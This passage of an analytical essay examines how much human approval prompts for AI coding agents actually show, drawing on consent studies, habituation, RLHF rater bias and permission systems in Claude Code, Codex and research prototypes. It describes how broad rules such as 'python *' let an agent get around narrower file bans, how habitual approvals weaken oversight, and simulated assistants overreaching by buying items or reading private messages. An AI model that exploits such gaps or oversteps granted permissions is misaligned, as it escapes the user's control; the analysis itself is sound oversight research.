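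In another experiment, 40 volunteers in the United States installed a browser extension that showed them cookie notices during their normal browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page, a less drastic change, raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though people could still refuse on a later page. People did not go past the first page in 93 percent of interactions.

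The volunteers later saw a chart of their answers. Eleven of them disagreed, at least somewhat, that those answers reflected their ideal privacy settings, and another eleven agreed only somewhat. Some had wanted to reach the website quickly or feared that it would not work if they refused. People who accepted every notice said they had done so to make the window go away. This group was small, young and mostly recruited through a university, but it is useful to know what people thought of their own choices, which an acceptance rate does not show.

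A cookie notice interrupts someone who wants to read a page and asks for something that mainly benefits the website. A coding agent asks to take a step in a task the user assigned, so the user is much more likely to want the step. The cookie experiments show that defaults and button placement can produce very high acceptance on their own, so 97 percent approval of an agent's prompts cannot establish that people wanted the actions, though the experiments also do not show that most of those actions were unwanted.

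### Whether people believed they could refuse

A person has a real alternative only if they can refuse, the consequences of refusing are tolerable, and they believe they can refuse. With Android's list, anyone who objected to one permission had to give up the whole app. Cookie notices often did let people refuse, but many visitors did not believe it. In a survey for *(Un)informed Consent*, 94 people answered a question about what would happen if they clicked "Decline". Of these, 28 expected to lose access to the website and another 17 expected parts of it to stop working. Twelve thought the site would carry on as if they had accepted. Only four explicitly said that they would still be able to use it.

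Fewer than one in 200 eligible visitors took that survey, so the proportions may not hold for visitors in general. But the answers show that even when both buttons are visible, some people click "accept" because they think "decline" will shut them out, so they have not turned down a real alternative.

*Trained to accept?* (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog, with different wording and layouts, on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Politely worded requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. The paper attributes this to long experience with licence agreements, which people must accept before they can use a program. It seems that some users carried this habit over to a dialog that did give them a choice, and that reminding them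 of the choice was enough to change their answer.

A coding agent's user can normally refuse a command, but the agent may then stop and leave the user to explain what to do instead, or it may carry on another way, as Codex did in the debugging session that Salerno and colleagues described. A user who expects either outcome may approve a command despite having doubts about it. That approval still authorises the command, but it is weaker evidence that the command was acceptable than approval from someone who could easily have refused.

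### Agreeing to later actions

The strongest claim in the table is that a person who approves an action would also approve similar ones. An Android permission was already a lasting approval of this kind, because the owner saw the list once, at installation, and the app could then use its permissions without asking again. Many people did not realise how much they were approving. In the survey by Felt and colleagues, only 37 percent of respondents selected the option that an app with permission to take pictures could do so at any time.

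People both underestimated and overestimated what permissions allowed. In 17 percent of all answers, they selected some of the things a permission allowed but missed others. In another 15 percent, they added powers that the permission did not include. Someone who underestimates a permission has authorised less than the software records, and the record does not show the difference.

Firefox's SSL warning let people separate a single decision from a lasting one. To get past the warning, they had to open a second dialog, where a box for remembering the exception permanently was already ticked. Akhawe and Felt found that people unticked the box 21 percent of the time. Those people were willing to take a risk, or at least consider it, but did not want the browser to repeat their choice automatically. The other 79 percent may not all have wanted a permanent exception, because the cookie experiments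 show that people often leave a ticked box alone.

The default answer in an agent's prompt could have a similar effect. If Visual Studio Code made "Always Allow" the default instead of "Allow Once", the cookie results suggest that users would create many more standing rules without changing their views about the commands.

### What an approval tells other people

When an agent causes damage, people who were not there read the record of approvals. An employer, customer, insurer or court may want to know who let the agent delete the customer's data, and the record shows that a particular person said yes. Organisations have good reasons to keep such records. For example, European data protection law requires a website that relies on consent to be able to show that the visitor gave it.

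The record can also shift responsibility to the person who clicked. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, this is fair when the person truly authorised the action, because authorising an action includes taking responsibility for it. It is much less fair when the click satisfied the software's rules but the person did not understand the command or had no practical way to examine it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this risk the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. This happens when the operator had little real control over what went wrong but was the closest person to it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three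 Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators working from confusing instruments took much of the blame. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to fly by hand after the autopilot disconnected.

The argument is stronger for some approvals than for others. Among the reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues examined, the clearest candidates for a moral crumple zone are those in which the prompt gave the person too little information to judge the action. Cases in which people had turned on automatic approval are harder to classify, because those people chose it and benefited from it, but constant prompts may have pushed them into that choice.

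There is a reasonable case for holding users at least partly responsible. They choose to run the agent and can stop it, and they often know better than its maker which files on their machine are irreplaceable. The browser study also shows that people can heed a warning when it is rare, clear and usually right. This is compatible with Elish's view, since she objects only to giving people more responsibility than their control justifies, and both the user and the company can be responsible for the same accident.

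What the company could foresee also matters. If habituation is a normal response to repetition, as the brain-imaging studies indicate, a designer who shows people hundreds of similar prompts can expect them to stop reading. A company that has measured this among its own users has a weak case for presenting a click as proof of careful review.

*Trained to accept?* used the time people took to respond, and whether they opened the online help, as signs that an answer was considered and not automatic. Neither is conclusive, since an expert may recognise a safe command in a second and a distracted person may leave a prompt open for ten minutes. But an investigator who also knew exactly what the prompt had displayed, and how many prompts had come before it, could begin to tell whether the person had reviewed the command.

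## How much a learner can infer from one approval

A learner here is any system that draws conclusions from clicks, such as a model in training or software that proposes standing rules. It has to determine whether an action was acceptable, meaning that the person would have allowed it after reading the prompt and understanding the consequences. A click is evidence about that, and probability theory offers a way to measure its strength.

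### The value of a single click

By Bayes' rule, the probability that an action is acceptable, given that someone approved it, is

P(acceptable | approve) = P(approve | acceptable) × P(acceptable) / P(approve)

where the vertical bar means "given". The probability that the action is unacceptable has the same form. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(approve) and leaves a formula for the odds:

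posterior odds = prior odds × P(approve | acceptable) / P(approve | unacceptable)

The prior odds describe the learner's belief before the click, and the posterior odds describe its belief afterwards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often people approve acceptable actions than unacceptable ones. If the ratio is 1, an approval doesn't change the learner's belief.

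In the experiment with planted commands, testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and approved the other 86.4 percent. Anthropic did not report how often people approve acceptable commands, so the calculation here assumes 98 percent. An acceptable command is then about 1.13 times as likely to be approved as a dangerous one (0.98/0.864). If a learner starts with a 50 percent probability that a command is acceptable, one approval should raise it to about 53 percent.

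| Click | Likelihood ratio | A 50 percent prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, all testers | 0.98/0.864 = 1.13 | 53% |
| Approval, early in a session | 0.98/0.83 = 1.18 | 54% |
| Approval, after 50 or more prompts | 0.98/0.95 = 1.03 | 51% |
| Refusal, all testers | 0.02/0.136 = 0.15 | 13% |

A refusal is much stronger evidence than an approval, because the reviewer is about 6.8 times as likely to refuse an unacceptable command as an acceptable one. If a reviewer instead approved 98 percent of acceptable commands and only 10 percent of unacceptable ones, a single approval would raise the probability that a command is acceptable from 50 percent to 91 percent.

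The ratio for an approval hardly depends on the assumption that people approve 98 percent of acceptable commands. If they approved all of them, the ratio would only reach 1/0.864, or about 1.16. The ratio for a refusal is more sensitive to this assumption. If people refused 5 percent of acceptable commands instead of 2 percent, it would drop from 6.8 to 2.7.

Most of what a coding agent proposes is probably fine, so an even prior is unrealistic, though convenient for arithmetic. Suppose again that five requests in 1,000 are unacceptable. At the same rates, people would refuse about 20 acceptable requests and fewer than one unacceptable request. A refusal would raise the chance that a request was unacceptable about sixfold, from 0.5 percent to about 3 percent, but the request would still probably be acceptable. The refusal still determines what the agent may do, even though it doesn't prove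 that the request was bad.

When the danger is in a file that the prompt doesn't show, even careful readers are about as likely to approve a dangerous action as a safe one, so the likelihood ratio for an approval is close to 1.

### Ten approvals from one habit

If each approval multiplies the odds that an action is acceptable by 1.13, ten approvals of the same kind of action should multiply them by about 3.5, raising a 50 percent prior to 78 percent. A hundred would make the learner practically certain. This multiplication is valid only if the answers are independent of each other given whether the action is acceptable.

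Suppose instead that 86.4 percent of people approve everything, while the rest refuse a dangerous command every time they see it. Ten approvals from one person are then as likely as one, because anyone who approves the command once will approve it every time. If the 2 percent who refuse an acceptable command are just as consistent, the ratio after ten approvals is still 1.13 and the learner should stay at 53 percent. Real users are between these two cases.

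When any two answers have a correlation of ρ, n answers are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones for estimating an average, according to a standard statistical formula. With a correlation of 0.5, ten answers are worth fewer than two independent ones, and more answers can never bring the total above two.

Asking more people doesn't necessarily help, because they may share the same bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study this problem in data labelling. In their example, a label wrongly marks the longer of two answers as better, and reviewers who like long answers keep confirming it. They prove that a system which treats such confirmations as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. They also show that further checks can be useless, because a confirmation may be just as likely when the label is wrong and the reviewers are biased as when the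 label is right.

Asking for a fresh label, instead of an opinion on the existing one, can sometimes break the tie. For a coding agent, that might mean asking a colleague what the agent should do next before showing them the command it proposed. Tracking shared bias brought modest gains in the experiments. Where bias made repeated checks unreliable, expected loss averaged 4.65 percent lower than with a method that estimated correctness and bias separately.

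### What averaging cannot remove

A single click is weak evidence, but a developer who trains a model can pool clicks from thousands of people, which removes much of the random error and can produce strong evidence. If 1,000 people answered independently, about 980 would approve an acceptable command and about 864 would approve a dangerous one, a difference far too large to be chance.

But the developer has to know what approval rate to expect for an acceptable command. A majority vote would label the dangerous command acceptable, because 864 of the 1,000 people approved it, and adding more people would make that wrong answer more certain. Comparing approval rates works better, but other influences can shift those rates. If an agent usually proposed a dangerous command late in long sessions, about 95 percent of people might approve it. A harmless command that people found annoying could easily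 be approved less often.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction for people who rate a model's answers. Random errors from stress or tiredness tend to cancel out as the data grows, but if stress or tiredness persistently pushes raters' judgements the same way, the average shifts, even when the raters never influence each other. The paper proposes ways to look for such shifts in RLHF data but does not show that they have occurred.

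Some evidence suggests that unreliable ratings are skewed in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated nearly identical material more than once. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm score of 100, and a reworded version a score of 0.

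In the dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of the prompts. This suggests that unreliable raters are more permissive, much like people who click through approval prompts. But the consistent raters may not be right either, since someone who gives nearly everything a very high harm score will look consistent because the scale leaves little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

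*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) compared random noise with systematic bias by adding each to the human ratings used to train a system that predicts them. With random noise in 30 percent of the ratings, the system still explained more than half of the variation in people's scores. Bias did more damage, and the share fell below 40 percent when half of the ratings were biased. Because these figures come from different amounts of corruption, they do not show exactly how much worse bias is than noise.

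### What else the person could have chosen

The meaning of a click also depends on the other options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built a general theory of learning from people on this idea. They treat every human signal, from demonstrating a task to switching off a robot, as a choice from a set of options. A learner has to identify those options and work out what the agent would do under each. If people tend to pick options with better results, the probability of choosing option c is

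P(c) = exp(β × reward of c) / the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

Here exp is the exponential function, and the reward of c is how good its outcome is for the person. The number β, often called the rationality coefficient, sets how closely choices follow rewards. At β = 0 people choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the formula commonly used to train reward models.

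When someone switches off a robot instead of letting it carry on, the learner can infer that stopping seemed better to that person than the rest of the planned movement. An approval prompt with two buttons supports a similarly narrow conclusion. If a user approves `npm test`, the learner can infer that running the tests seemed better than stopping, but not that it was the best command to run.

Suppose one programmer wants to run the whole test suite and another would prefer a single test file. Each values their favourite at 2, the other run at 1 and stopping at 0. The agent proposes the whole suite. With β = 1, the formula gives these approval rates:

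| Options in the prompt | Wants the whole suite | Prefers one file | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse | 88% | 73% | 1.2 |
| Approve, refuse or edit to one file | 67% | 24% | 2.7 |

When the prompt has only two buttons, both programmers usually approve, so the agent learns little about which of them it is working for. Adding an "edit" button lowers the approval rate but makes each approval more informative, because the person could have corrected the command and chose not to. A button for "do it another way" would have a similar effect.

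The meaning of a refusal also depends on the options available. If a prompt offers only approval and refusal, a programmer might refuse a command because it is dangerous or because it is nearly right. If the programmer could have edited the command but refused it instead, a small correction probably wasn't enough. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction still led through lava. A learner that considered why the person had switched the robot off instead of correcting it became more confident that lava was bad than a learner that ignored the unused option.

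This reasoning can mislead the learner if the person never considered the other option. When the simulated people chose at random between correcting and switching off, a learner that assumed the choice was deliberate reached badly distorted conclusions. A user who hasn't noticed the "edit" button poses the same problem, as do the website visitors who expected "Decline" to lock them out, because they were choosing among fewer options than the screen offered.

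### Assuming that people choose too well

A learner also has to assume a value for β, and if that value is too high, it will mistake errors for firm preferences. If a prompt has two buttons, and running an acceptable command is worth 1 more than stopping while running an unacceptable one is worth 1 less, the likelihood ratio for an approval is exp(β).

| Assumed β | Assumed approval rate for unacceptable commands | A 50 percent prior becomes |
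|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99% |

Anthropic's testers approved 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands, so one approval should have raised the learner's confidence that a command was acceptable to only 53 percent. At β = 3, the same approval would make it 95 percent confident.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that when a person makes a poor choice, the probability of that choice under their true preferences shrinks exponentially as β, the learner's assumed level of human rationality, rises. The learner therefore rejects the person's true preferences in favour of others under which the mistake was intended. Setting β too low is safer. The learner then needs more evidence, but if the person chooses perfectly, their true preferences remain among the best explanations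 at any β. Simulations with demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops also showed that overestimating β is riskier than underestimating it.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β by giving people a known goal and checking how well their feedback serves it. Estimating β this way improved learning in a study with seven users and in simulations of short-sighted people. It did not help when the simulated people were systematically over-optimistic, because β is a single number for noise and could not describe a bias in one direction.

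Approval habits create the same difficulty. In the formula, people approve a command less than half the time if running it is worse than stopping, so no positive β can produce an approval rate of 86.4 percent. One fix is to add a fixed bonus for pressing "approve", whatever the command, to represent habit or the wish to get back to work. With the assumed 98 percent approval rate for acceptable commands, a β of about 1.0 and a bonus of about 2.9 reproduce both rates. In this model, the bonus affects the decision nearly three times as strongly as the merits of the command. The test environment may also have made some approvals more reasonable than the model implies.

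*Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming a person follows the standard formula harmed learning far more than the irrational behaviour itself. A predictable irrational habit need not ruin the data if the learner's model accounts for it.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) report in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that current RLHF methods often give each rater a separate β. They point out that this is too rigid, because someone can be reliable on some kinds of question and unreliable on others, and they describe newer methods that let β vary with the context. For approval prompts, β would also have to change within a session, since the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment was much lower after many prompts.

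### Careless users and acceptable actions

These corrections require some idea of how careless people are, and the clicks alone may not be enough to estimate it. If users refuse 3 percent of prompts, they could be reading every prompt carefully and finding 3 percent of the actions unacceptable. They could also be reading one prompt in ten and approving the rest automatically, while 30 percent of the actions are unacceptable.

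Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe this problem for chatbot users who choose between two answers. They give each user an attentiveness score from 0, for choosing at random, to 1, for choosing as a careful person would. If a user picks model A's answer 60 percent of the time, the user may be fully attentive and model A slightly better. But a user with an attentiveness of only 0.2 would pick model A's answer just as often if it were always better.

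One way to identify inattentive users is to have them choose between answers from two models of different quality. Experts label a few dozen examples to establish how often careful people prefer the stronger model, and users who choose it much less often are probably not paying attention. In tests with simulated users, training only on the 80 percent who seemed most attentive usually produced a better model. In one comparison, the trained model's win rate against the original rose from 58 to 64 percent. When both answers came from the same model, the win rate stayed at 59 percent because nothing distinguished attentive users from careless ones.

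Cai and Li's careless users pick either answer with equal probability, so their choices add noise to the data but don't bias it. But careless users of an approval prompt nearly always choose the same answer. A method for learning from approvals would have to model that bias, and it would still need some commands whose correct answer is known.

### The same click for a better agent

People also judge an action against what they have come to expect from the agent. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but slightly slow route. Workers rated each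 step on a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

The first step of that last round was identical for everyone, but on average workers praised it if it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punished it otherwise. The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Individual ratings varied widely, but the difference between the bad dogs and each of the other groups was unlikely to be due to chance.

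The paper models this kind of feedback as an advantage, meaning the value of an action minus the average value of what the agent would normally do in that situation. Suppose an agent can fix a bug in three ways, worth 1, 2 and 3 to the user. If it normally uses the worst method, switching to the middle one has an advantage of 1. If it normally uses the best, switching to the middle one has an advantage of −1. Once the agent always uses a good method, that method's advantage is zero, so praise can decrease even though the method is as good as before.

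Treating feedback as an action's fixed value can teach the wrong lesson. In one demonstration, a trainer had given a robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball. Under an older algorithm, TAMER, a later single reward for staying still made the robot start moving, because the smaller reward lowered the algorithm's estimate of the value of staying still. Under the researchers' own algorithm, COACH, any reward made the robot more likely to repeat the action, so this problem did not occur. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to an agent that learned from raw images in Minecraft.

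A programmer answering an approval prompt is usually trying to finish a task, not to teach the agent, so their standard may shift less than the dog trainers' did. But someone might still approve a clumsy database script in March because the agent's earlier attempts had all failed, then refuse the same script in September because the agent usually writes better ones by then. A learner that pools the two answers would treat them as contradictory, although the person wanted the best script available both times.

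The likelihood ratio can also change as the agent improves. A better agent proposes fewer unacceptable actions, so more of the approvals are correct. But if people watch a reliable agent less closely, as some did in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, they approve the remaining bad actions more often, and the learner can infer less from each approval.

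## How approvals become standing permissions

A permission system can generalise from clicks without calculating a likelihood ratio, either when a person accepts an "always allow" option or when software predicts new permissions from old answers. A person can also write rules before the agent starts. This avoids generalising from a click, but the person still has to decide about actions that nobody has seen yet.

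### What an "always allow" rule covers

Most saved rules are patterns like `npm test *`, which Claude Code compares with the text of each proposed command. The table shows which commands some patterns match. Most of the examples come from Anthropic's documentation.

| Rule | A command the person may have seen | What else the rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | `npm test` | No other command, though the script behind it can change |
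| `git log *` | `git log --oneline main` | Any other `git log` command |
| `git *` | `git log --oneline main` | Every git command, including ones that discard unsaved work |
| `devbox run *` | `devbox run npm test` | `devbox run rm -rf .`, which tries to delete the current folder |
| `python *` | `python report.py` | Any Python program |

The last rule is the broadest because Python will run any code it is given, whether in a file the agent wrote a minute ago or in the command itself. That code can delete a folder, or read a password file and send it to a server. Someone who reads `report.py`, approves it and then permits `python *` has allowed the agent to run any Python program after examining only one.

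A broad permission rule can also let an agent get around a narrower ban. Claude Code lets users forbid the agent to read particular files, and the ban covers the agent's file tools and familiar commands such as `cat`. It does not cover a Python script that opens the file itself, so Anthropic recommends a sandbox for that case. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7 percent of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. People tend to set limits by what an action does, but a rule for `python *` matches only how a command begins, so it can give the agent that access.

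Claude Code has some safeguards against overly broad permission rules. It offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the choice would permit. It also splits chained commands, so permission for `npm test` does not cover `npm test && rm -rf build`. If a person chooses "don't ask again" for a chain, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five rules from one click. These safeguards work on the text of the command, so they do little to limit an interpreter, where the danger is in the code it runs.

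Codex saves its rules more widely. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, when a user adds a command to the allow list, Codex saves the rule in the user's home folder rather than in the project, and then runs matching commands outside the sandbox without a prompt. Codex may also suggest the pattern, which OpenAI tells users to review carefully. The user then has to decide both whether this command may run and whether the pattern is a sensible limit. The limit is harder to judge because the pattern also covers commands that are not on the screen. People who edit the rules file can add examples of commands that should and should not match, and Codex checks them when it loads the file. For its own engineers, OpenAI allows common harmless commands and blocks or requires approval for specific dangerous ones.

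When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad rules that permit every shell command, any interpreter command or any script started through a package manager, but keeps narrow rules such as `npm test`. The automatic reviewer can therefore check a Python command that the user's own rule would have let through. Anthropic explains that Claude Code restores the broad rules when the user leaves auto mode. In manual mode, which has no automatic reviewer, the broad rules apply in full.

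Auto mode is also quite strict about approvals that users type in conversation. If a user tells Claude that a blocked action is fine, the reviewer normally applies this to one action, unless the user grants a standing permission. The message must also name what makes the action dangerous. For example, a forced push can overwrite a project's shared history, so "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. A prohibition such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, but it can be lost if the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message.

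It makes sense for the software to generalise refusals more readily than approvals. A refusal is usually stronger evidence, and extending an approval too far may lose the user's data, whereas extending a refusal too far means the user has to answer another question.

Whether a standing rule is worth accepting depends on how often the person catches bad commands when prompted. Suppose one command in 1,000 is unacceptable and each prompt takes five seconds to answer. A person who catches 13.6 percent of bad commands, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, would answer about 7,350 prompts for each one stopped, which would take about ten hours. A person who catches 90 percent would answer about 1,110, which would take about an hour and a half. The less attentive person therefore gives up much less protection by accepting the rule.

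This calculation assumes that the rule covers only the kind of command the person had been seeing, but an interpreter rule also allows commands that the person would have found alarming enough to stop. Some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave blanket approval but kept certain tools, commands or credentials off limits, and 22.4 percent of survey respondents said they refused to give blanket permission.

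### Rules written before the agent starts

A person who sets rules in advance can think about them without a half-finished task waiting. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this approach with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including sorting email, booking a ride to the airport and planning a trip. The assigned tasks required eleven of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

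Ting Yan's study compared three permission designs. Under per-action approval, 34 people allowed or refused each of the 18 actions. Under automatic review, a model let eight of the required actions run and referred the other ten actions, including all those that overreached, to 44 people. The remaining 35 people set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

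The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, 39.6 percent, compared with 59.6 percent under per-action approval and 53.9 percent under automatic review. After statistical adjustment, the gap with per-action approval was 20.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap with automatic review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions proceed.

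Most of the 140 rules left the decision to the person, with 114 set to "ask", 16 to "never" and only 10 to "allow". The 35 people faced 245 overreach actions between them. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the person, who approved 133. People had approved by hand 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when they saw a prompt for it.

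| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Own rule said "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
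| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column leaves out people whose rules had already allowed or blocked the action. If the strictest people chose "never", those who still saw prompts would have been more lenient than average, which could raise the approval rates. But among all participants, 60 percent of the overreach went ahead in the group that wrote rules, compared with 40 percent under per-action approval.

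A flaw in the recruitment also seems unlikely to explain the gap. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then added more only to the group that wrote rules. In the original random sample, the difference from per-action approval was 25 points, although only 16 people in that sample had written rules.

Why people approved more after writing rules is unclear. They may have felt they had already protected themselves, or a prompt they had asked for may have seemed like a routine confirmation. Seeing fewer prompts is a poor explanation, because the people under automatic review saw slightly fewer still and approved less.

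The case for advance rules also assumes that people will commit to firm ones. Before the simulated day, all the participants said how an assistant should handle two examples in each category. Yan found 56 cases in which someone had answered "never" to a matching example but later saw the overreach action in a prompt because their rule said "ask". They approved it in 24 of those cases. The details may have changed their minds, which is a good reason to choose "ask". But if they were just in a hurry, an "ask" rule could not stop them from approving an action they had earlier ruled out.

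This flexibility had a downside in the private-information category, where every action was overreach and "never" would have blocked them all without stopping anything useful. Ten people chose "never", two chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". They could not have known which actions would come up that day, and "never" rules can also do harm. Across the other categories, they blocked 11 required actions.

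Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, not by what the person wanted. Calling the airport went beyond the request, but a traveller might welcome it, and the same could be true of cheap insurance. Without the airport call, people who wrote rules approved 61 percent of the remaining prompts, compared with 32 percent under per-action approval, so this one harmless action does not account for the difference. The experiment also involved no real money or messages. It is good evidence that these rules stopped fewer unrequested actions than per-action approval did, but weaker evidence that they let through more unwanted ones.

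People who wrote rules answered an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They took 129 seconds in total, including the time spent on the rules, compared with 142 seconds under per-action approval, though this difference could be due to chance. The time saved would probably grow over weeks of use, because people need to write the rules only once.

A plain-language rule also needs software that can tell which actions it covers. Yan classified the actions by hand for the experiment, then separately tested a model that classified 120 tools from their descriptions. A simulated "never" rule missed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others. A rule about deletion is closer to what people care about than a rule about `python *`, but software applies it less predictably.

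Yan suggests that software could help people write narrower rules. If someone repeatedly approves messages to one colleague, the software could propose a rule allowing messages to that colleague and keep asking for approval to message new recipients. It would generalise from past approvals, but the rule would take effect only if the person confirmed it.

### Predicting what a person would allow

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a more ambitious system, which makes the decision itself by predicting whether a user would share a piece of data. They recruited 205 people and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. In scenarios about travel, health, finance and other topics, each person decided which data the assistant could share with which tools, choosing from "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask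 me next time" and "never share".

The model combines two methods. A language model predicts the person's next decision from some of their earlier decisions and details such as their age group, education and attitude to privacy. Collaborative filtering finds people with similar histories and predicts that the person will choose as they did. When this second prediction is confident, the language model receives it as additional guidance.

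The combined model predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly, but it wrongly granted permission in 15.2 percent of the cases where the person had chosen "never share". Another version acted only when it was confident and left the other decisions to the user. Its accuracy was 94.4 percent, but it covered only 25.9 percent of requests, so people would still have to answer about three in four.

The test data contained 5,244 decisions to allow and 2,319 to refuse, so a program that always predicted "allow" would be right 69.3 percent of the time. The model's accuracy was about 16 points higher. Without any of the person's past decisions, its accuracy was 66.9 percent, slightly worse than always predicting "allow". Adding decisions from just one to four earlier scenarios raised it to 77.7 percent.

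These figures cover only the "always" and "never" answers. Averaged across all topics, those made up about 45 percent of people's choices, and in the rest people wanted the assistant to ask again. Leaving out the one-time answers keeps the model from treating permission for today as permission for next month. But the test also left out the decisions people were least willing to settle in advance, so the model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it would handle them.

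The larger difficulty is that the researchers scored the model against users' own decisions, which were often too generous. A model that copied those decisions perfectly would score 100 percent and still overshare. The researchers call sharing data that a task does not need "over-permissioning", and only 3 percent of participants never did it. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78 percent of the time when they mistakenly believed it was needed, and about 38 percent of the time even when they recognised that it was not.

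The model also did best for people whose choices varied little. It reached 98 percent accuracy for one very consistent user, but only 49 percent for a user who shared freely in some areas and refused in others. Someone who approves everything without reading would be the most consistent user, so high accuracy for one person can mean either that the model has learned a considered preference or that the person always presses "yes".

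To get considered answers, Wu and colleagues first asked participants about their privacy concerns and warned them that tools might request unnecessary data. Answering questions about permissions was also the participants' main task, rather than an interruption to other work. A model trained the same way on ordinary approval clicks might learn worse habits. The researchers present their model as a proof of concept and say that a full system must let users correct it and revoke permissions.

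### A coding agent that learns when to ask

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to programming. Hedwig is an experimental coding agent that learns from past sessions how often to consult its user. Its designers first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The designers also argue that people often discover how much supervision they want only after working with an agent for a while, so a fixed setting will not suit them for long.

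Hedwig first records interaction traces, which include the user's approvals and refusals, corrections to the code, changes to plans, test results and signs of how carefully the user reviewed a change. It stores corrections and instructions as short notes, which it can add to the language model's prompt in later tasks. A separate program uses the traces to decide whether a proposed action needs a check-in, and the language model never receives that program's scores.

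The program describes each proposed action with 13 numbers, called features. They include the size of the edit, how much of the project it could affect, whether it touches security, how confident the model is, and how often the user approved or refused similar actions. It combines these features by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃

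Each x is a feature, each w is a weight that sets how much the feature matters, and b is a constant. The score p can be read as the estimated probability that the user would approve. Hedwig's designers set the starting weights, and the program adjusts them after every decision, which is why the method is called online learning. In the usual form of this adjustment, each weight changes by

η × (y − p) × x

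where y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the program expects approval with a probability of 0.95. If the user approves, y − p is 0.05. If the user refuses, it is −0.95, so an unexpected refusal moves the weights 19 times as far as an expected approval.

In the demonstration, the score leads to one of three outcomes.

| Score | What Hedwig does |
|---|---|
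| Above 0.90 | Lets the action run and lists it only in the session summary |
| From 0.20 to 0.90 | Lets the action run but flags it for the user to inspect afterwards |
| Below 0.20 | Stops and asks the user |

Based on the score alone, the program prompts the user only when it expects them to refuse more than 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4 percent of the planted dangerous commands. A program that learned to predict those testers accurately would score such a command at about 0.86, and under Hedwig's thresholds it would run the dangerous command and flag it afterwards. Late in a session, when testers approved about 95 percent, it would run the command without flagging it.

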